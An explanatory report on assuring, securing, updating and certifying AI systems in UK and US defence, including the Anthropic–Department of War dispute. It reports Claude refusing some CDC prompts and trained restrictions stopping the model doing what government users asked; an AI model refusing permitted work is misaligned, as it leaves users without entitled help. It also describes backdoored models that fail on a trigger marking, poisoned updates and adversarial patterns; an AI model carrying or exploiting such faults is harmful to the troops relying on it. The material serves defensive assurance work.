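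The ministry's project team must require the supplier to demonstrate its competence and provide evidence that matches the intended use. Someone must document where all the training and test data came from. A supplier that has built on other people's software, as most do, must give a compelling argument that this has not undermined confidence in the product. A model must come with a record of its assumptions and known weaknesses, so the maker of the identifier would have to disclose the poor results at −10°C.

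CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet set concrete terms for the duty to monitor performance after delivery. But a newer guide, the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, sets out what the ministry expects of suppliers. The law firm Burges Salmon describes it as an important indication of how suppliers should design their systems and present their evidence.

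Each major defence organisation also has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that suitable checks are in place across its AI projects. When a project moves from the buying organisation to the Army, the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using the product. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers' work, they do not test or certify systems, and project staff manage most risks locally. The assurance case should name the risk owner on its first page so that the officer and the project staff do not each assume that the other has accepted the risk.

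### Progress and difficulties with JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence reports that 17 organisations, from the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office, had appointed a senior officer by October 2025. More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had built JSP 936 into their existing checks. The ministry calls its progress "formative". In some organisations, technical experts supported the senior officer on top of their main jobs. This worked for selected projects but will not be enough as the use of AI grows. These findings rest on the officers' own statements, so they are better evidence that the structure exists than that it catches unsafe systems.

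*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, examines why JSP 936 is hard to apply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary, describes their method as a structured interpretive review, meaning they worked through the directive's requirements and grouped the practical problems. Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethical questions. They conclude that JSP 936 is a sound foundation but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it. A review of the text can show where teams are likely to struggle, but not how often they actually do or how badly it affects them.

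The ministry partly anticipated this. In its cover note to JSP 936, it calls the directive an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry has not published the second part, which contains the detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk, so a small supplier may have to ask its customer what a good assessment looks like, and the customer may not have the staff to answer. CETaS and CSEP's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, from two British research centres, finds that UK defence lacks the people and infrastructure to assure AI on a large scale by itself.

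### Senior review, legal review and the programme's decision

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior review only for autonomous weapons that it does not exempt. Under the 2023 text, the review has two rounds, the second of which comes before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. In the second round, they check that testing has covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, that operators can understand and control the weapon, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

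It is hard to judge how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and in 2023 the department told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Research and field experiments fall outside it, so a weapon can fly in experiments for years before senior officials must review it.

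A week after the White House ordered an update of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would protect them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The legal review covers all weapons, including those exempt from the senior review. Military lawyers ask whether a specific rule of international law bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can aim it at a military target. The last answer rarely changes for an ordinary shell, but for an armed version of the invented reconnaissance drone it depends on the model's error rates and operating limits, so the lawyers need the test sheet. If retraining changes how the model identifies civilian lorries,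 they should repeat the review.

The chemical identifier is not a weapon, so neither review applies to it. The programme decides whether to field it, and a separate security approval is also needed. Under the department's long-standing safety rules, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a higher official must accept a serious or high one, with the agreement of a representative of the users. The decontamination crews who will wear the masks therefore have a say in whether to accept the greater risks.

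### Policies that do not reach the programme office

A programme manager can only act on guidance that appears in the documents the programme has to produce. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) checked whether official guidance told a team what to do at each step of the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They worked through an imagined programme for an AI system that runs in the field without a reliable network, combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator. They did the same for an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

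The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, they rated it explicit in one area out of five and partial in the rest:

| Area | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that a team may overlook |
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for where training data comes from and how well people label it |
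| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Upkeep | Partial | Thresholds that trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan, or a review that checks whether oversight works |

Because this record is missing, investigators might be unable to tell after an accident whether a software bug or corrupted training data led the system to recommend a wrong target. A well-informed team can fill these gaps by itself, but as Lugo and Davis point out, it has to know what to ask for. Otherwise it will probably accept whatever the contractor proposes.

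Only one person, the member of the pair with experience of defence purchasing, rated the guidance, so another expert might draw the line between "partial" and "explicit" differently. The study also covers planning for an imaginary programme, and its November 2025 list of documents omits Manual 5000.101 on testing AI. The main finding still looks sound, because including the manual could not have raised the testing rating, which was already the highest, and would have done little to raise the ratings for upkeep or oversight.

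Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI, with a required annex on data and written triggers for retraining, rollback and new approval. A programme office can put the same items in its own contract without waiting for the Pentagon to agree. For example, it can require the maker of the identifier to list the source of every training spectrum and to repeat the chamber trials whenever it retrains the model.

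### Fielding with limits

An official who finds the evidence incomplete can do more than approve or refuse. JSP 936 requires measures that keep a system's behaviour within bounds, and suggests limits on place, time and function. An official can also limit who uses the device. For the identifier, the limits might be:

| Limit | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Six specialist teams that took part in the mask exercises | Another unit borrows a device |
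| Places | Sites above 0°C and within an hour of a laboratory | An attack happens on a freezing night |
| Functions | The device names threats but never displays a harmless substance | Crews treat a blank display as "harmless" |
| Duration | Six months | Officials extend it repeatedly without new evidence |

Each limit should address a specific doubt. The temperature limit addresses the weak results in the cold, and the device can enforce it with its own thermometer. The limit on functions prevents the most dangerous message, which is the name of a harmless substance when the sample is nerve agent. To enforce the time limit, a named officer should recall the devices on a fixed date unless the approving official renews the decision. The devices should not lock themselves, because they might do so during an incident.

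Limited fielding is often a good way to learn, but it cannot supply every kind of missing evidence. Suppose the six teams test 1,000 samples in six months and 1 sample in 1,000 is a threat. They can expect about 20 false alarms, enough to show which household powders cause them. But there is a 37% chance that they will encounter no threats, so six months without a reported miss would be almost no evidence of how often the device misses nerve agents. The official should lift the limits only after chamber trials with more cold samples and with agent from another laboratory, even if the teams are happy with the device.

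An urgent need can justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't improve the evidence about the device. If a chemical attack is likely next week and the crews have only unreliable test papers, the official could reasonably issue the identifier and record the doubts about it, so that the crews know about its weakness in the cold and testing resumes once the emergency has passed.

### The counter-drone memo

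The Pentagon is now applying this kind of urgency to counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones. After a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up domestic approval of these systems, whether or not they use AI. The memo requires officials to treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. The memo also calls for a single process to cut security approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing.

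*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel named in the earlier version.

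The argument for speed is partly that paperwork can't keep up with improvements in drones. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". There is also good evidence that some of the delay makes nobody safer. The DoD Inspector General (2026) counted more than 20 departmental documents on using counter-drone systems within the United States and its territories, some of them contradictory. Resolving those contradictions would save time without removing any tests. The shared hazard assessments would too, provided that someone checks whether an assessment made at a desert base still holds beside an airport.

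An incident in Texas supports the case for more checks. In February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss fired a laser weapon on loan from the Pentagon at what they took to be drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. A trial that mixed drones with balloons, birds and kites might have prevented this, as might contacting the aviation authorities beforehand, but more tests of the laser's power or aim would not have.

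Officials seldom write down the numbers that determine whether a further trial is worth the delay. Suppose a counter-drone system would prevent one serious incident a month, and a three-month trial has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause 20 equally serious incidents. The delay would allow three incidents, but the trial would prevent four on average, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is only one in ten, the trial would prevent two on average, and the base should install the system now.

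An official who refuses a request must report the refusal as a risk in the memo's log, but Vincent describes no matching duty for an official who approves a system with gaps in its testing. A cautious official therefore has a reason to approve even when the trial would be worthwhile. The department could correct this by having officials record in the same log what each approved system has not yet been tested against, and what limits apply until those tests are done.

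## Securing, updating and withdrawing a fielded model

An official's approval covers one version of a model under stated conditions. After that, an enemy may capture the device, the supplier will offer updates, and the vehicles or chemicals the device encounters will change. The programme office must therefore decide who may alter the model, which changes need new tests, and when to withdraw the device.

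### When an enemy has the device

A drone in the field lacks the guards and locked doors of a data centre, so anyone who finds one after a crash can take it apart. If its model file is unencrypted, they can copy the parameters and run the model on their own computers. They can then test it on thousands of pictures to learn which paint, netting or camera angle makes it miss a tank. The whole fleet shares that weakness, so losing one drone can endanger the rest.

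Someone with brief access to the device during a repair, or to the memory stick that carries an update, could install an altered model that passes routine checks and fails only when a particular marking is in view. An attacker can use *deceptive inputs* without any access to the device. These are objects or signals designed to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a painted pattern that makes it classify a tank as a lorry.

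| Threat | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copied parameters | Encryption, with the key in a separate security chip | The device has to decrypt the model to run it, so a captor who keeps it switched on may still get a copy |
| Altered model | A digital signature that the device checks before it loads the model | Faults that were in the model before anyone signed it |
| Deceptive input | A second kind of sensor, and testers who try to fool the model | Tricks that the testers did not think of |

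To sign a model, the developer's computer reduces the file to a short number, called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The computer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The device recalculates the fingerprint, checks it against the signature using the matching public key, and does not load the model if the check fails. *Secure start-up* extends this check to the rest of the software. A small program fixed in the chip checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the model. Without this chain, an attacker could change the device's software to remove the check on the model.

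A valid signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is any good. If someone corrupted the training data, the developer may sign the resulting model without knowing about the corruption.

*Tamper response* erases the encryption key when sensors detect that someone has opened the case. Erasing a 32-byte key is much faster than erasing a model of several gigabytes and leaves the model just as unreadable. But a false trigger disables a working device. If each of 200 hypothetical chemical identifiers has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of erasing its key after a hard knock, the fleet loses one device every five days on average, and crews knock equipment about most in an emergency. The identifier's buyers might reasonably choose encryption and signatures without tamper response. Tamper response is easier to justify on a drone that will often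 come down behind enemy lines.

### Cyber tests after fielding

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February, sets out the American rules for testing such protections. It applies to all the department's systems, including those already in service when there is a relevant change, such as a new software release, component or mission. Relevant changes also include events that leave the device untouched, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, a new method of attack, or a change in the channels that deliver the software. A drone that nobody has updated for a year may therefore need new tests.

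Several of the manual's requirements suit offline devices. Testers must try the system with its network disrupted or disconnected, and evaluate the procedures for installing updates and checking the configuration. For the invented drone, they might hand a soldier a memory stick holding an unsigned model and see whether the drone accepts it. Programmes must also budget for equipment that testers can destroy or restore, which they would need to test tamper response. Cyber tests must come before every security authorisation throughout the system's life.

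Under the manual, these tests do not replace operational testing, because a model can be secure and still mistake a farmer's lorry for a military one.

### Who may change or disable the model

Whoever holds the signing key decides what the device will run. Memorandum 11 addresses this kind of control by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

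The sentence leaves some doubt about whether the government can approve a shutdown in advance or only a modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies "prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying, and omits the word "materially". The memorandum does not define a material modification, so the contract has to define one.

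The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the demand as a ban on "kill switches", with contract termination as the backstop. But ending a contract does not help a unit whose drones have just stopped working. It would be safer to build the rule into the device, so that it loads a model only if both the supplier and the programme office have signed it. Neither the supplier acting alone nor an enemy who stole only the supplier's key could then change the model.

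Testers can also look for hidden ways to disable a device. An expired licence can stop a drone just as a remote command can, so testers can disconnect the device from every network, set its clock forward two years and check that it still works.

The drawback of this rule is that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch the devices off itself and has to persuade an official to act. The contract should therefore give the supplier a deadline for reporting such faults and name the official who can withdraw the model.

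### The dispute over Anthropic

In 2026, supplier control became the subject of a legal dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, and the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

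On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes it from sensitive defence work.

The government first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. An Anthropic executive gave evidence that a deployed model is static, and that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not rebut this. In the California case, it argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. However, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still claiming in May that the company might "pull the plug".

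NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware. This argument has some merit, because no practical test can rule out behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. But it applies to every supplier of large models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

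The remaining issue was trust in the company itself. The government cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, its statements to the press, and an executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive had already told the department that the company did not object to that use. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer argues that if the model does not meet the government's needs, the government can simply not buy it.

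Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, and the court held that an open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage.

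On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The 2018 law in that case has a broader definition, covering "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks.

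The different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement between the courts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress had other threats in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains subject to the other.

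### A model already on an offline device

The military uses Claude through partner companies' platforms. A supplier has even less control over a model on an offline drone. Unless the drone has an expiring licence or a hidden connection, the supplier cannot monitor, change or switch off the model, and the drone will keep working even if the supplier and the customer have a dispute.

Restrictions trained into a model remain after it is fielded. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. A medic whose offline assistant refused a request would have to wait for the next update. Before fielding a language model, testers should therefore give it several hundred requests from real missions and count the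 refusals.

The supplier can also influence an offline device through updates. An update can introduce a fault, deliberately or not, but the customer can inspect the new model before anyone depends on it. If the supplier stops sending updates, the device gradually becomes less useful as people find security holes in its software and the enemy brings in new vehicles.

CSIS recommends that British contracts place a model's parameters, training data and settings with a neutral third party, and require notice before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service. These terms would allow another company to take over, though it would need time to learn how the original supplier trained the model.

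### Which changes need which tests

Repeating every test after every change would make updates very slow, so the programme office should agree in advance which tests each kind of change requires. For the hypothetical drone, the list might be:

| Change | What can go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (retrained parameters) | The model gets worse at something it used to do well | All the model tests, with a comparison of old and new answers; some flights; the supervisor trial if the model now makes different kinds of mistake |
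| New compression of the same model | Borderline answers change | The same comparison, alarm thresholds, speed and heat |
| New chip | Rounding, speed and power use change | The same comparison, speed, heat, battery life and start-up checks |
| New camera | The model sees colours, blur or detail that it did not see in training | New pictures from that camera, followed by flights |
| New place of use | Vehicles, ground and weather are unfamiliar | Local pictures, some local flights, and a new estimate of how common each kind of vehicle is |

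A new place of use is the easiest change to overlook because the device itself stays the same. If a unit moves the drone from a desert to a snowy forest, the signatures still match and the software still starts, but the test results come from a different environment.

CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates to British defence AI, such as retraining on fresh data from the same conditions. Changes to the model's design, operating conditions or level of risk would still need full testing. CSIS cites a warning from the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often for a full round of qualification each time. The proposal would save time, but even routine retraining can make a model worse at recognising a particular vehicle. It would be safer to compare the old and new versions' answers before choosing between the faster route and full testing.

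### An update that corrects 120 answers and spoils 80

Suppose the supplier retrains the drone's model, and testers run the old and new versions on 5,000 images, each showing one vehicle. The two versions give different answers on 200 of them. The new version corrects 120 old mistakes and makes 80 new ones, so it gets 40 more images right, and accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points. If the two versions were equally accurate in the long run, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

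The testers then sort the changes by the harm that each kind of mistake does:

| Kind of mistake | New mistakes | Old mistakes corrected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle missed | 18 | 6 | +12 |
| Civilian vehicle labelled as military | 10 | 24 | −14 |
| Armoured vehicle and military transport confused | 52 | 90 | −38 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | −40 |

The new version misses armoured vehicles more often than the old one, and this is the most serious mistake for a patrol. If the images include 800 armoured vehicles, the old version misses 24 (3%) and the new version misses 36 (4.5%). With a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, the old version passes and the new one fails. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 36 or fewer more than a quarter of the time, and 90% confidence requires that chance to be no more than one in ten.

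Even without a fixed limit, the update might do more harm than good. Suppose the programme office assigns 1 point of harm to confusing two military types and 10 points to labelling a civilian vehicle as military. The update then reduces harm from these two kinds of mistake by 14 × 10 + 38 = 178 points. The 12 extra misses outweigh this reduction if each counts for 15 points or more. The office should take these values from its risk assessment before it sees the results.

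The 18 newly missed vehicles should also be examined. If 15 of them are covered in snow, a unit in the desert could install the update while a northern unit keeps the old version, although the programme would then have to support both. If the 18 have nothing obvious in common, the developers need to retrain the model again.

### Updates in days instead of months

The US Navy's Project AMMO, run with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, aimed to cut model update times from months to days. The models help uncrewed underwater vehicles recognise mines and other objects in sonar images. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle, like a jammed drone, cannot rely on a radio link. Operators usually have to recover the vehicle before they can copy its recordings or load a new model.

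There is good reason to update a mine-detection model quickly, since an enemy whose mines keep being found will try another kind. But frequent updates give a programme more chances to accept a bad one. If a supplier sends an update every two weeks and each one falls just short of its target, tests at 90% confidence have about a 94% chance of passing at least one within a year. A programme that updates this often needs stricter tests, or a regular full evaluation that does not depend on the individual updates.

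A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September also directs military organisations to use AI to deliver software faster (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It classes AI-written code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. On the drone, those functions would include the run-time monitor and the signature check.

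Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An accident investigator would also need to know which model each drone was carrying on the day of the accident, so the programme should keep both records. The instruction requires organisations to monitor the performance of AI continuously in operation, but they can only approximate this for a device without a communications link.

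### Monitoring without a link

A model's parameters do not change by themselves, but its accuracy can still fall when the things it has to recognise change, such as when the enemy repaints its lorries or drug makers switch to a new powder. Engineers call this loss of accuracy *drift*. The evidence in the Anthropic case that a deployed model cannot degrade on its own is therefore compatible with CSIS's warning that a system that tested well can fail six months later.

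To detect drift on an offline device, the programme first needs good logs. Each entry should record the time, the model version, the answer, its confidence, the conditions and the operator's response, plus the input where space allows. If one of the chemical identifier's spectra is 8 kilobytes, 1,000 readings need only 8 megabytes. The drone cannot store all its video, but it can store the cropped picture of each vehicle and a random selection of frames in which it found nothing, so that reviewers can check for missed tanks.

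Logs are useful to a captor too. The device can encrypt each entry with a public key while the matching secret key stays at the base. The device can then still add to the log, but nobody who captures it can read the earlier entries.

Someone still has to check which answers were right. Suppose analysts check 200 randomly chosen vehicle labels each month. At the usual error rate of 2%, they should find about four mistakes, but if the rate has risen to 6%, they should find about 12. If they investigate whenever they find eight or more, they would have a false alarm in about one month in 20 and would catch the rise more than nine times in ten.

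Random checks like these will almost never catch a rare error such as a missed nerve agent, so the identifier also needs regular trials with real agent.

Some signs of drift appear before anyone has confirmed what the samples were. For example, the identifier's share of "no match" results might rise from 5% to 15%, either because the device has deteriorated or because the samples have changed. A daily reading of a harmless reference substance helps distinguish the two. If that reading is weak, the lens may be dirty or the laser may be failing. If it is normal, the crews are probably encountering unfamiliar substances.

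The time between log collections limits how quickly anyone can notice a problem. If 40 identifiers each take five readings a day, up to 6,000 readings can build up before anyone looks at them when logs are collected monthly, and up to 1,400 when they are collected weekly. More frequent collection takes crews' time, so it makes most sense just after an update or a move to a new place.

### Withdrawing the device and reporting incidents

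CSIS recommends that contracts set out in advance what will prompt a decision to retrain a model, such as signs of drift or reports from operators, and who will make that decision. Withdrawal needs the same treatment, because officials under pressure may keep waiting for more evidence. The triggers for the two invented devices might include:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
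| The identifier misses a confirmed nerve agent | All crews stop using its harmless readings | The official who approved it |
| Analysts find eight or more errors in 200 vehicle labels | Operators check every label while the analysts look for the cause | Programme office |
| An enemy captures a working drone | The programme replaces any shared keys and tests for tricks that the enemy could learn from the model | Programme office |
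| A model's fingerprint does not match the approved version | The unit stops using that device and keeps it for investigators | Unit commander |

Nobody can withdraw an offline model by sending it a command. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. An organisation can carry out such an order only if it knows which devices contain which model and where they are. The programme office should record this information from the first delivery and practise a recall with a few devices.

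Restoring the previous version of a model is often quicker than recalling the device, but many devices block older software so that an attacker cannot reinstall a version with a known weakness. The programme office can get round this block by re-signing the old model under a new version number. It should test this procedure before an emergency and check that the old model does not reintroduce a weakness that the update fixed.

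Memorandum 11 defines *AI incident response* to cover accidental malfunctions as well as attacks, from preparation to recovery. The cyber testing manual requires programmes to track cyber deficiencies in a military database, but a wrong label caused by fog may not count as one. The Senate committee has proposed a repository for AI failures, but the proposal is not yet law. Each programme should therefore specify where operators report such errors.

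A crew that suspects a reading is wrong should keep the sample, write down what they did, and leave the device alone until someone has copied its log, because an update could erase the evidence. Their report also has to reach every other crew with the same model. If the identifier has reported a nerve agent as washing powder, a phone call or radio message can warn the other crews within hours, long before anyone can deliver a corrected model.

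## Who should certify these deployments

A city fire department that buys the invented chemical identifier cannot run its own trials with nerve agent, so it has to trust somebody else's statement that the device works. An army that buys the invented reconnaissance drone from an ally has to do the same. A certificate should make such a statement easier to trust, because a recognised body has checked something against a known standard, but buyers often misjudge what the body checked.

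### What a certificate can cover

| What the certifier examines | Example for the chemical identifier | What the buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A product | One version of the model, on one type of hardware, detects 99% of listed nerve agents | How well a retrained model would do |
| A management system | The supplier assesses risks and records where its training data came from | Whether the identifier recognises anything |
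| A person | A firefighter has passed a test on using the device | Whether the device gives correct answers |
| A test laboratory | The laboratory prepares samples and measures results correctly | Whether any device it tested did well |

The best-known certificate for AI covers an organisation's management system. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, which requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, manage its data and suppliers, assign responsibilities, and correct the problems it finds. Auditors read records and interview staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks, and names the parts of the organisation it covers.

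The standard does not set a maximum error rate. Two suppliers could both hold the certificate even if one's identifier misses 1% of nerve agents and the other's misses 20%, provided each followed its own procedure for deciding what was acceptable. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate, and a year later it argued that its model Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Both claims can be true, because a well-run company can know that its product is unfit for a particular use.

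Good management probably leads to better products on average, but the evidence is thin. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) treat the link as a widely accepted premise and note that proving it would take long-term studies across several fields.

A product certificate must specify exactly which product it covers. *Beyond accuracy*, the study of British and European assurance documents, also tested eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o, which sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 policy topics. All eight were right about 68% to 70% of the time, but they disagreed on the topic of 24% of the questions. If a certificate named only "GPT-4o", a buyer would not know which configuration had passed. For an edge device, the certificate should identify the exact model file, its numerical precision, the chip, the settings and the operating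 limits.

### The supplier

Self-certification is quick and cheap because the supplier already knows the device's design secrets. Many product laws allow it. Even the EU's AI Act lets suppliers check their own compliance for most uses on its high-risk list.

The main objection to certification by the supplier is that a supplier with a sale at stake can get a better result without lying, by choosing what to count. In the parliamentary experiment, keeping only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised one configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any of its answers. A drone maker could similarly raise its score by leaving out pictures it considered too blurred to be a fair test.

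Self-certification can also fail when a regulator supervises it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees make many certification decisions on its behalf, including for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. The FAA still delegates, partly because it could not employ enough engineers to check everything itself.

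A reasonable compromise is to let the supplier certify whatever the buyer can easily check. A fire department can test the identifier's weight and battery life in an afternoon, so it would soon discover a false claim. It has no way to check nerve-agent detection, so someone other than the supplier should certify that.

### The programme that buys the device

In the United States, paragraph 3.5 of Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's procedure for operational testing of AI, makes the programme manager "responsible for completing required certifications" under two other departmental documents. The paragraph does not create a certificate for AI or name a body that could issue one. "Completing" probably means obtaining certifications that other rules already require, so the paragraph is weak support for letting a programme certify its own model.

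The programme knows the mission better than an outsider does, and it can use the contract to get information. The manual tells testers to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them the developer's data, trained parameters and training settings. A private laboratory cannot require a supplier to provide these.

But past programmes have given Congress reasons for distrust. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. Three years later, Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

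Governments differ on how much checking to leave to the buyer. *Beyond accuracy* finds that British documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, while EU documents give providers substantial testing duties. A defence buyer needs both kinds of check, because the supplier can measure how the identifier performs on a list of powders, but only the buyer knows which powders its crews encounter.

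### Independent government testers

DOT&E approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon programme cannot go into full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. The office does not issue certificates and cannot veto a weapon. But its staff can see classified data and have no stake in whether the weapon sells or stays on schedule.

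In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work was hindering the rapid deployment of weapons. *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that former senior defence officials agreed the cuts could speed up fielding but warned that the Pentagon could lose critical independent oversight.

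GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that this is a warning about risk. GAO did not confirm a case in which it had happened.

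The office has regained some of its staff. The figures in GAO's staffing table add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The letter from Senator Warren's office, citing the same audit, gives the starting figure as 126. The office had therefore recovered to between about a third and a half of its former size, depending on which starting figure is used. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

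Many AI projects may never reach the oversight list kept by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Pentagon's "middle tier" route is for prototypes and products that it wants to field within about five years, which suits fast-changing technology such as AI. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on this route. DOT&E staff told the Government Accountability Office that the military services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

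The office may also lose most of its funding. The first three figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), and the last comes from a draft from a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee (2026).

| Financial year | Funds for operational test and evaluation |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $348.7 million |
| 2026, approved by Congress | $336.1 million |
| 2027, requested by the Pentagon | $112.4 million |
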